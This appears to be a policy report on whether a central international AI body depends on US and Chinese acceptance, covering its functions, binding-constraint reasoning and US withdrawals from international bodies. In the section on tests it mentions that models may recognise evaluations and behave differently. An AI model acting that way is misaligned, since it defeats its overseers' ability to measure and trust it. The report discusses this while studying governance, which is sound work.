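# US and Chinese acceptance as the limit on any central international AI body

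## What a central AI body would do, and the forums that might become one

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work that governments, international organisations and companies do together on its risks and benefits. They write principles, agree technical standards, publish scientific reports and hold summits. Many organisations share this work, and none leads it. Some researchers and governments would like most work on governing advanced AI to run through a single international forum, called a central body or hub. It would focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

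*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises one such plan, Robinson's 2025 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency under the auspices of the United Nations (UN). The plan depends on the agreement of the United States and China, which would start negotiating at once so that a first version of the agency could exist by 2028.

### Four jobs for a central body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of the field, lists eight functions that international institutions might perform, some as ambitious as jointly developing frontier AI. Four jobs matter most for a central body: assessing the science, setting standards and tests, sharing incident reports, and verifying that states keep to agreed limits. These jobs would place very different demands on a state that hosts leading developers.

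Assessing the science means collecting evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, weighing it, and telling governments where experts agree. A panel can begin with published research without any state's permission, but evidence that companies keep private is harder to get. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 independent experts, developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The report also notes the value of evidence gathered after release, such as anonymised usage figures. A science body therefore needs data from companies, and a host state can help by pressing its companies to release some. This is a small concession for the state because it involves no inspections.

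A standard sets out what a developer should measure and how. A test, or evaluation, takes the measurement, for instance by checking whether a model can help a novice break into a computer network. Committees can write standards from general technical knowledge, but testing requires access to the model, and the United Nations report gives several reasons why published scores are a poor substitute. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Many older tests have become too easy to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Some models may recognise that they are being tested and perform differently. One remedy is to train a second program to look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Outsiders can do that with a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access than a customer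 has.

A hub that ran its own tests would thus need access to the models, ideally before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, and that the order disclaims any mandatory licence. An international tester would therefore be asking American companies for access that their own government does not require them to give it.

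Incident reports describe harm or near misses caused by AI systems in use. Tanner and colleagues record that the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed sharing such reports at their June 2026 summit. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to a precedent from medicine, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which countries report epidemics and the organisation tracks them across regions. Parts of a system for AI already exist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of incidents, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

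For a worldwide version, the host state would have to make its developers report to it, then quickly pass on what it learned, even when the facts embarrassed a leading national company or exposed a security hole. A reporting requirement cannot fully cover open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and their producers cannot see how people use them.

Verifying limits would require the most from states. To verify a ban on training runs above a certain size, for example, parties to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would accept continuous on-site checks of how chips are running at declared computing sites. Operators would declare each job, and a technical body would have some jobs rerun to check the declarations. The same body could restrict the speed of the links between chips so that the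 machines could still answer users' questions but not carry out forbidden training.

A state might declare some sites and hide others, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes inspections for undeclared clusters, satellite images, and checks of building designs for concealed rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, with the START nuclear arms treaty as the precedent. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside. This would be harder politically than technically, because the host state would be admitting foreigners to some of its most valuable industrial sites.

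The usual model for a central AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the doubts about copying it: AI develops faster than institutions respond, and governments have no shared sense of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. The IAEA's own powers are also limited, because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, states apply export controls themselves. An AI inspectorate would likewise depend on its members to act on what it found.

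### One body or many

Political scientists call the present arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, none of which ranks above the others. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other regimes to ask whether a single umbrella body would govern AI better. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization governs most of trade, for example, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. A central body has more power over its members and costs less to take part in, which matters for poor states that cannot staff dozens of meetings. It also prevents contradictions between agreements, such as when the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of gases that heat the climate. But central bodies are slow to build (the Kyoto Protocol on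 climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force), and when one fails, the failure affects everything it governs. Strict rules also keep powerful states out, while rules loose enough to bring them in may achieve little. With many forums, a state can choose the one that suits it, which can break a deadlock or undermine a serious negotiation. Cihon, Maas and Kemp favour neither side in general. They think a well-designed central body could help, but a bad one that stood in the way of better efforts would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also allow that the real obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case redesigning the institutions would not remove it.

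Some researchers conclude that a new treaty or agency is out of reach for now. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that they would instead strengthen the existing complex of institutions and let different states join different parts of it.

### The candidates

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) assesses the science. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over an American objection. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a discussion forum open to all 193 member states. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links national AI safety institutes, and its members include the United States but not China. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes such institutes as state-backed technical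 bodies concerned with safety. In 2025 China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The United States and China both belong to several older organisations, including the International Telecommunication Union, the G20 and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to hold direct talks on AI, which Washington calls a dialogue on "super intelligence" and Beijing calls a dialogue on AI.

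These forums admit states on different terms. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, coded the entry rules of fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments. Four are open to every state, and two of those are Chinese initiatives. Another four, including the network of safety institutes, require members to share certain values. The remaining seven are regional arrangements, clubs, or, in the OECD's case, a body that selects members by capability. The researchers chose the fifteen as a cross-section of a field with more than a hundred institutions, and they coded WAICO from its proposed design, so the counts illustrate a pattern but don't measure the whole field.

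### Why two countries come first

One argument for starting with the United States and China is their share of the hardware. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. According to the UN Panel, the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in 2025, China had about 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%.

The Panel counted only known AI supercomputers. The summary of its report refers to "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers", but the fuller text refers to the 500 "largest-known" clusters. The numbers come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources up to early 2025. They included a system if it stood on one campus, used AI chips, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading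 system when it began operating. They then added up the chips' advertised maximum speeds. The country shares are based on 470 systems.

The 75% is a share of theoretical capacity and does not measure how much useful training those machines do. It also counts machines by location, though a company abroad may rent them through a cloud service. More importantly, Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They believe the split between countries is broadly representative but warn that it could change dramatically. The figures are the best public estimate for early 2025, and an error of several points in either share would still leave every other country far behind.

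The United States and China also lead on other measures, but the gap between them varies. According to the United Nations report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those everywhere else produced 13, so the two countries accounted for 88% of the total. The American lead is much larger in chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research that includes a report updated in September 2026, puts the amount of AI computing power produced in 2026 by Huawei, China's main chip designer, at less than 4% of the amount produced by the American firm Nvidia.

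The best American and Chinese models, however, are close in performance. The anonymous website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts the gap between the top model from each country at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. A second website, besthub.dev, gives it as 2.7 percent, a different unit, and adds that the lead has changed hands since early 2025. Both are secondary sources. The scores come from Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. Similar scores there are weak evidence of similar ability in cyberattack or scientific research, where voters cannot easily judge the results. The figure was also nine months old by December 2026, which is a long time in this field. On one estimate in the UN Panel's report, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

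A central AI body would need both the United States, which has most of the known hardware, and China, its closest competitor. Neither government can simply guarantee its developers' cooperation, since private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025.

### Three degrees of acceptance

Governments can accept a forum to different degrees, and much confusion about who "supports" international AI governance comes from treating those degrees as the same. The lowest degree is attending, which means sending someone to listen and state the government's position. The United States did this at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues note that it took part at working level and that a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke for it. Officials of that rank explain policy but can rarely commit their government to a new one.

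Endorsing a declaration or joint statement goes further, because the government risks some embarrassment if it then does the opposite. But its signature gives nobody the right to examine a model or enter a data centre. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, for instance, the United States and 34 other countries signed such a statement, which favoured a pro-growth approach to AI.

Accepting obligations means promising to do something specific that others can check, such as handing over test results, reporting an incident or admitting an inspector. For this kind of acceptance, what the state does when compliance is inconvenient matters far more than the rank of the officials or the warmth of the speeches.

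*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national efforts, has separate indicators for some of these things: membership of specialist safety bodies, participation in multilateral governance, signatures on joint statements, and joint evaluations. The separation is useful because the four jobs need different degrees of acceptance. A science panel can do much of its work if governments only attend, as long as it has access to researchers and data. Common standards need at least endorsement, or developers will keep following their own. Regular access to unreleased models needs either an obligation or a series of voluntary agreements that companies can end. Reliable incident reporting needs obligations, and verification cannot start without them.

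## How a refusal by one power stops a central body, and what else could stop it

A central AI body could fail for many reasons besides an American or Chinese refusal. Economists' idea of a binding constraint offers a way to decide which obstacle matters most.

The term "binding constraint" comes from optimization, the mathematics of getting the best result within limits. Suppose a bakery has flour for 100 loaves a day but oven space for only 60. Oven space is the binding constraint, because the bakery could make more bread with a little more of it, but not with more flour. A limit's shadow price, also called its Lagrange multiplier, measures how much the result would improve if the limit eased slightly. The shadow price of flour is zero until the bakery has oven space for 100 loaves, after which flour becomes the binding constraint.

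Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, applied the idea to developing economies. Some countries had carried out long lists of recommended reforms in the 1990s and still grew slowly. The three economists advised governments to look for the obstacle whose removal would help most, and to spend their limited political capital there. Their reasoning starts from this equation:

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(sᵢ − pᵢ)/∂τⱼ

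The average person's welfare is u, and τⱼ is the size of one distortion in the economy, such as a tax that discourages investment. Activity i is worth sᵢ to society and pᵢ to the private people who carry it out. If the government shrinks distortion j a little, welfare rises directly by λⱼ, the distortion's shadow price, for each unit of reduction. The sum adds the side effects on every other distorted activity, which can cancel the gain. For example, cutting a tariff on parts may do harm in a country that also protects the finished product, because the country then makes even more of something it already overproduces. Since nobody can work out most side effects in advance, Hausmann and colleagues rank obstacles by the direct gain alone and rely on a large gain to outweigh any harm from side effects.

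Reducing the biggest distortion in an economy need not bring the biggest gain. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing hardly matters in a country where nobody has a project worth borrowing for. Similarly, settling the most heated dispute at an AI summit might change very little.

### Turning the idea into a test

When a constraint is binding, people give up a lot to get around it, and results improve if it happens to loosen. Brazil and El Salvador both saved and invested little, but a shortage of savings held back only Brazil. In 1998 Brazil's foreign bonds carried a premium of 12.26 percentage points, and its overnight interest rate was above 30% after inflation. El Salvador's banks had more money than local customers wanted to borrow, so they lent it in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment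 did not change.

The main limit on a central AI body is the obstacle whose removal would most improve the body's work if all the others remained. Which obstacle that is depends on the body's job, because a science panel and an inspectorate need different things.

Calling American or Chinese consent the binding limit on a central AI body requires comparing it with other possible limits. Santos and Hani stress in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that a constraint is the most binding one only relative to the other candidates. They also describe how a government can remove an obstacle in name only. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, yet in six of ten countries surveyed, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. Similarly, a great power that took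 a seat in an AI body but accepted no obligations would complete the membership list without making the body's work easier.

In *Constraints to growth*, Mercer-Blackman writes that development banks using the method seldom end up with priorities, because almost any issue can look like a major constraint in some context. AI governance could have the same problem, since experts on chips, law or diplomacy could each argue that their own subject is the main constraint. The best protection is to say beforehand what evidence would show that an obstacle binds first.

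### When a state joins

A state joins a body if its benefits inside, minus its costs inside, are at least equal to its outside option, which is what it gets by staying out:

B − C ≥ O

The condition follows a standard view of international organisations, set out by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. States build institutions to serve their own goals and abandon those that do not benefit them over the long run, so a member can lose a vote and still have good reason to stay. Koremenos and colleagues also assume that states dislike risk. A government might therefore refuse inspections that carry a small chance of exposing a military secret, even if they would probably be harmless.

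For the United States or China, the benefits of joining could include knowledge of the other's systems, restraint on the other's developers, and influence over standards. The drawbacks could include leaked secrets, slower development, and conflict with domestic companies. A country that stayed out could still act alone or use other forums. It would also share in any benefits the body produced for non-members, since a safer Chinese model benefits Americans whether or not the United States is a member.

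All three quantities depend on what the rival does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspection body has benefits worth 10 to the United States if China is also a member, and drawbacks worth 6. The net gain is 4, so the United States joins if staying out while China joins is worth only 3. Without China, the benefits fall to 4 and membership produces a loss of 2, so the United States prefers to stay out and get zero. If China's numbers are the same, the two stable outcomes are that both join or both stay out. Each government would join if it were confident that the other would.

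If an unrestrained developer gains a larger lead over a restrained one, the value of staying out while the rival joins might rise from 3 to 5. Each government then does better outside whatever the other does, so the body never starts, although both would have preferred joint membership (worth 4) to no body. Reliable promises from both sides are enough in the earlier version, but in this one, a prisoner's dilemma, the body also needs a penalty for staying out or a reward that only members receive.

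In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes such a reward. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose regulation an international agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. This would make staying out much less attractive to a country that depends on imported chips. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips and whose government would have to enforce the ban. The threat would also have less force against China, because the export controls Belfield would build on already withhold chips from it. An offer to lift those controls might persuade China more, but the United States would have to make it. Belfield also assumes that progress at the frontier will keep requiring more computing power, and he accepts that the case for his plan would be much weaker otherwise.

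The joining condition applies separately to each degree of acceptance, so a government may be consistent if it sends officials to meetings but refuses to admit inspectors.

### How a refusal does damage

When a power refuses to join, the most direct loss is access to its developers. In many fields a few states matter far more than the rest, and Koremenos and colleagues cite oil, copper and bauxite production as examples. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated. Belfield estimated in 2024 that international governance could focus on five to ten companies, and that many steps in the chip supply chain had only one to three suppliers. He compares this with sensitive nuclear goods, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Concentration makes a body with the right members easier to run, because it has few companies to deal with, but it also means that one state's refusal can cut off access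 to most of them. American companies could still voluntarily open their models to an international tester if Washington stayed out without forbidding it, but the tester would have no remedy if a company changed its mind.

A refusal also takes away money and skilled staff. Koremenos and colleagues expect members who contribute more to an institution to have more control over it. If one power pays the budget that two would have shared, it will probably want more influence over appointments and priorities, which gives the absent power a better reason to stay away. Other states could fill a gap in the budget more easily than they could restore the balance of control.

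When one power stays outside a central body, the members may fear falling behind. If the United States accepted a limit on training and China remained outside, American developers would be held back while a competitor carried on, and every Chinese advance would strengthen the case in Washington for leaving. The rule could collapse even if no member had broken it. Institutions with hard enforcement problems tend to restrict their membership for a related reason. Koremenos and colleagues cite George Downs and David Rocke's point that when one of three parties breaks a treaty, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. A frontier AI body cannot easily avoid this problem by keeping its membership small, because the state most likely to cause it may be the United States or China, the two members it most needs.

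The last danger is a competing body. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe two responses by coalitions that dislike an institution and cannot change it from within. They may move their business to another existing forum (regime shifting) or found a new one (competitive regime creation). Both require a credible outside option, which powerful states find more easily than weak ones.

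In the late 1970s, for example, American companies wanted stronger protection for their patents in developing countries, and asked for it at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Each country has one vote there, and the developing countries wanted weaker obligations, so the talks stalled. The United States and its allies then took the subject to the world trade negotiations, where they could offer lower tariffs and threaten sanctions. Those negotiations produced the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which set minimum standards for every member of the World Trade Organization. WIPO survived, but it was soon helping countries comply with rules written elsewhere. It recovered some of its role years later, when the trade talks also stalled.

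An institution can often prevent such a move by giving the unhappy coalition some of what it wants. In Morse and Keohane's account, this works if the threat to leave is believable and nobody with a veto blocks the concession. A central AI body would have trouble meeting the second condition, because a change that persuaded Washington to join might make membership unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa. The side effects in the growth equation are similar, in that fixing one fault makes another worse.

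A second organisation does not always weaken the existing one. Guey and colleagues see the Chinese-led WAICO as competitive regime creation, but Morse and Keohane apply that label only where the new body's rules conflict with or significantly modify the old body's. An organisation that trained engineers in poor countries would not conflict with one that inspected data centres. The training organisation would start to compete if it issued its own safety certificates, or if states could cite their membership as a reason to turn inspectors away.

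### A worked example with computing power

About 75% of the counted computing power is in the United States and 15% is in China, so a body without the United States can cover at most 25% of it, and a body without China at most 85%. Actual coverage could be lower, because other states might also stay out and members might not apply the rules to every machine.

The effect of losing coverage depends on how the body does good. Suppose the precautions developers take are worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 in member states and 0.5 elsewhere. Suppose also that 60% of the evidence a science panel wants is public wherever it originates, and the remaining 40% reaches the panel only from member states, in proportion to their computing power. All of these numbers except the computing shares are invented.

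| Members | Computing power covered | Average care, weighted by computing power | Care taken by the least careful developer | Evidence open to a science panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 100% | 0.90 | 0.5 if any member cheats, otherwise 0.9 | 100% |
| All except China | 85% | 0.84 | 0.5 | 94% |
| All except the United States | 25% | 0.60 | 0.5 | 70% |
| All except both | 10% | 0.54 | 0.5 | 64% |

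Some harms grow with the amount of careless AI in use, as fraud or everyday errors might. The average is the better guide for these harms. American absence lowers it by 0.30 and Chinese absence by 0.06, in line with their shares of computing power, so American consent matters five times as much.

Other harms could come from a single developer if, for instance, a company lost control of a very capable system or released a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen. Safety then depends on the least careful developer. If either power stays outside, the figure is 0.5 whatever share of the world's computing power the body covers. A body that covered 85% would protect no better against this kind of disaster than one that covered 10%.

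This creates a difficulty for the binding-constraint test. If both powers are outside and the least careful developer decides the outcome, winning over only one of them achieves nothing. Each refusal therefore has a shadow price of zero, although removing both would raise the result from 0.5 to 0.9. In such a case, the two refusals together are the binding constraint. Once one power has joined, the other's refusal becomes the binding constraint, and removing it produces the whole gain. It would therefore be a mistake to measure the progress of a body meant to prevent catastrophe by counting how many of the two powers have signed.

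A scientific assessment is much less vulnerable to a refusal by either power. In the example, it keeps 94% of its evidence without China and 70% without the United States. The UN Panel provides some support for this, since it published a preliminary report in 2026 even though Washington had objected to its appointment. The Panel's evidence still had gaps, especially in what companies know about their own models, so the 60% public share invented for the example could easily be too high.

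The example is cruder than it looks in the table, even setting aside the gaps in the computing data. A body without the United States might still reach some American-owned machines in member states, and a body without China could still test Chinese models that anyone can download.

The rule about the least careful developer is an extreme case too. Taken literally, it means one reckless company in the remaining 10% could defeat a body that both powers had joined. The rule makes sense only for developers able to build a dangerous system. That group is small while frontier training remains very expensive, but it will grow if the cost of a given capability falls. Other defences, such as better computer security or screening of DNA orders, could also contain some of the damage from one careless developer. Outsiders may also take more care than the example assumes, because they have their own laws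 and do not want disasters either.

### Other obstacles that might bind first

Several rival obstacles may be causes of an American or Chinese refusal. Hausmann and colleagues handle a similar problem with a tree of questions. They ask whether investment is low because returns are poor or because finance is expensive, and then look for the cause of that. A refusal to join an AI body belongs near the top of such a tree. Below it might be weak verification, which makes the other power's promises harder to trust, or company lobbying, which makes joining politically harder. A rival obstacle binds first if removing it would let the work go ahead, either because the reluctant government would then agree or because the work never needed that government's agreement.

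Researchers think some verification tools, such as joint monitoring of the traffic in and out of data centres, could be ready soon. A trial in which American and Chinese inspectors watched each other's working data centres would be much stronger evidence than this forecast. Finding undeclared sites is harder than monitoring declared ones, because their owners have hidden them.

If verification were the main obstacle, the two governments would agree on a limit in principle and then fail to agree on how to check it. They might also spend heavily on joint trials of verification methods, as Brazil paid heavily for scarce savings. Neither has publicly accepted a limit on training that inspectors could check, and in September 2026 they agreed only to talk. This suggests that lack of political consent is a more immediate obstacle than technology. But officials may never propose a limit because they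 already believe nobody could verify it. A convincing demonstration of verification would help separate the two explanations, because if both governments still refused a limit, poor technology would not have been the main reason.

Company control of access could also stop a central body, because companies hold the models, the results of internal tests and the records of how people use their products. The UN Panel found that developers mostly decide what test data government experts see, and the American arrangement for access before release is voluntary. Both facts are good evidence that company control matters.

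Companies' control of their data may well limit a science panel before either government's refusal does. The UN Panel could publish over an American objection, but it could not make a company hand over data. If companies released much more data and the panel's reports improved sharply while the governments' positions stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that company control had been the limiting factor.

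For inspections the order is probably different. A determined government can pass a law requiring companies to admit inspectors, so company resistance would be the first limit only if companies kept resisting after their government had joined, for example by moving work abroad or delaying the law in court. Companies can also influence what the government wants before it decides whether to join. In Morse and Keohane's account of the patent dispute, American companies first persuaded the US government that it needed stronger rules, and the government then moved the issue to a different forum. An AI company that opposed inspections could keep the United States out of a body altogether in the same way, and to outsiders this would look like the government's own refusal.

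**Disagreement about purpose.** Governments may want different things from a central body. Guey and colleagues tried to measure this by scoring how much each of their fifteen AI bodies and instruments emphasizes several principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO's proposed design scored +2, the European Union's AI Act −2, and the UN dialogue and panel together zero. Six of the eight Western or like-minded bodies scored zero for emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, while WAICO and the UN bodies got the maximum.

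The split is believable but less precise than the scale suggests. The scale adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that stressed all five fully would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development. The scores also come from founding texts, which may leave out some of a government's reasons for joining a body, such as monitoring a rival.

States with different purposes can still reach an agreement by trading across subjects. Koremenos and colleagues note that environmental agreements often give poorer countries development aid or technology in return for their participation. An AI body could similarly combine safety rules with training and computing power for countries that lack them. The UN forums already combine these two agendas, but the United States still objected to the panel. The body's purpose would be the binding constraint if both powers joined and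 the work then stopped because they could not agree on an agenda. It would also appear to be the constraint if both powers rejected a broad body and then accepted a narrow one with similar duties.

A narrow technical forum may be possible even during a wider dispute. Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that technical cooperation on AI could continue alongside strategic rivalry, much as the European Union and Russia traded energy while their security relations worsened. He also expects this cooperation to do little to ease the rivalry. This is an analogy, not a finding about AI, but it fits the incentives, because with many technical standards nobody gains by breaking a rule that everyone else follows. By contrast, a company that secretly exceeds a limit on training could gain a great deal.

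There is little public evidence that a shortage of money holds back international work on AI. Some forums have only part of a formal structure. Guey and colleagues gave each case one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The UN dialogue and panel got three out of five, as did the network of safety institutes. The total does not measure how much money a body has or what it would do with more.

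The importance of money also depends on the job. A panel needs researchers and a small secretariat, and an inspectorate needs many more technical staff, but neither has to build a frontier model. A body that tried to develop frontier AI itself would cost far more. Extrapolating from earlier trends, Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run might need five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. A lack of money could stop such a project even if both powers supported it. For the smaller jobs, money is likely to be the obstacle if a body that already has a mandate, willing members and access to companies produces more when a donor pays for more staff. If a larger budget led only to more meetings, the obstacle would be something else, as it was when extra remittances failed to raise investment in El Salvador.

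**Resistance from other states.** Governments outside the two leading powers have recently been quite willing to join international initiatives, including the Washington statement and the WAICO agreement, but their signatures don't show whether they would admit inspectors.

These countries could still hinder a body that both powers supported, because a body often relies on its members to carry out its decisions. Morse and Keohane describe a case in which the UN Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people it had linked to al-Qaida. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European rule that enforced this against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi man, because he had been denied basic legal rights. The decision threatened the sanctions in 27 countries. The Security Council responded by appointing an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its sanctions list, and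 later made her recommendations much harder to overrule. By 2013 this process had removed 26 people and turned down 3 requests.

The court forced a reform, but the sanctions continued. Other states would probably have roughly the same effect on a central AI body. They could change how it treats them and might delay it for years, but they would have difficulty stopping one that Washington and Beijing both wanted. A few have more power than their share of computing suggests, such as the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML. Resistance from other states would be a tighter limit than US and Chinese acceptance if the two powers agreed on a body but it could not work because a third country refused to police its own companies or supply chain. No AI body has yet reached that point.

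The main obstacle could change quickly after an agreement. Hausmann and colleagues describe a similar shift in the Dominican Republic, which grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms and then had a banking crisis in 2002. Its weak institutions mattered more as the economy grew. If the United States and China both accepted inspections, inspectors would urgently need verification tools that hardly affect the outcome today, and companies willing to open their data centres. Building and testing those tools takes years, so there is a case for starting before either government agrees, even if consent is the main obstacle now.

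## What Washington and Beijing each require of a forum

A government that turns down an international AI body may object to the work itself or only to the organisation that would do it. Another host or a different membership might satisfy a government that objects only to the organisation, but would not satisfy one that objects to the work.

Officials tend to voice every objection at once, so their speeches seldom show whether a government objects to an activity or to an international body carrying it out. What the government does in other settings is better evidence. A state that tests its own companies' models, for instance, can hardly object to testing as such, though it may still object to an international laboratory doing it.

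### American policy before and after January 2025

President Joe Biden's administration often led international work on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored and which passed without a vote. That September it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which is open to states outside Europe. At home, Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

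These steps fell well short of international control. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, the United States did not ratify the convention, and the test results went to American officials. Biden also limited chip exports. According to *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*, the limits covered friendly countries such as India and Singapore as well as China.

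President Donald Trump revoked the order on safety tests on the day he took office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "onerous regulation" would unfairly help established companies and paralyse a promising technology, as Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance* reports.

The fullest statement of the new policy is the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the plan lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, among the bodies that have proposed rules or strategies for AI. It criticises too many of these efforts for favouring burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or for being influenced by Chinese companies that want to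 shape standards for facial recognition.

The plan directs the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in these organisations to argue for approaches that promote innovation and reflect American values. It does not direct officials to leave. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, interprets this as a call for active participation, since China might otherwise fill the gap. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that the plan undermines the consensus-based work of the same bodies. These readings can both be right, because a government may attend every meeting in order to keep a body from regulating. It would then accept the forum only in the weakest sense, by taking part in it.

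Later statements were blunter. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The later wording seems to rule out even a forum without central powers, which the earlier wording could allow, although Kratsios went on to complain specifically about bureaucracies and centralised control. *US Mission to the UN takes aim at human rights* (2026), a summary of American positions by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives a narrower version of the position, that no international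 body can impose central mandates that constrain AI.

According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, Washington argued at the September meetings that the UN is the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. Hosting a forum outside the UN would address the first objection but not the second, which applies to any body able to overrule its members.

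Kratsios also objected to some of the subject matter, calling existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). But the White House plan of two months earlier warned that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and directed the government to test for them. A body focused on terrorists and hackers would suit this outlook much better than one focused on machines that escape human control.

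The American position has moved even here. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that by September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was suggesting that talks with China could cover uncontrollable AI agents.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering American withdrawal from 66 international organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists all of them, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The decision followed a review that began with an executive order of 4 February 2025. For the UN entities, withdrawal means that American agencies stop participating or stop paying, as far as the law allows.

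In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the White House gave American security, prosperity and sovereignty as reasons for the withdrawal. It also accused many of the bodies of promoting "global governance", in a passage quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called organisations on the list redundant, mismanaged or ineffective, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026). Better management could address Rubio's complaint about waste, but it would not satisfy a government that considers the body a threat to its sovereignty.

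No organisation devoted to AI appears on the list, but several entries resemble parts of a central AI body. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research and has no power over its members. The UN Register of Conventional Arms collects voluntary reports from states on their trade in major weapons. The United States withdrew from both, so weak powers alone do not make a body acceptable to this administration. The climate panel is imperfect evidence for AI, because the administration has a separate dispute over climate policy. Washington's objection a month later to the UN Panel on AI is more direct evidence.

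Shared values were not enough either, since the list includes the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and a European centre on hybrid threats whose members belong to the European Union or NATO. It also includes the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build defences against cyberattacks.

The list omits the ITU, the OECD and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is modest evidence that Washington still finds them useful. The memorandum describes the president's review as ongoing, so the United States could later withdraw from them too.

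### The arrangements Washington prefers

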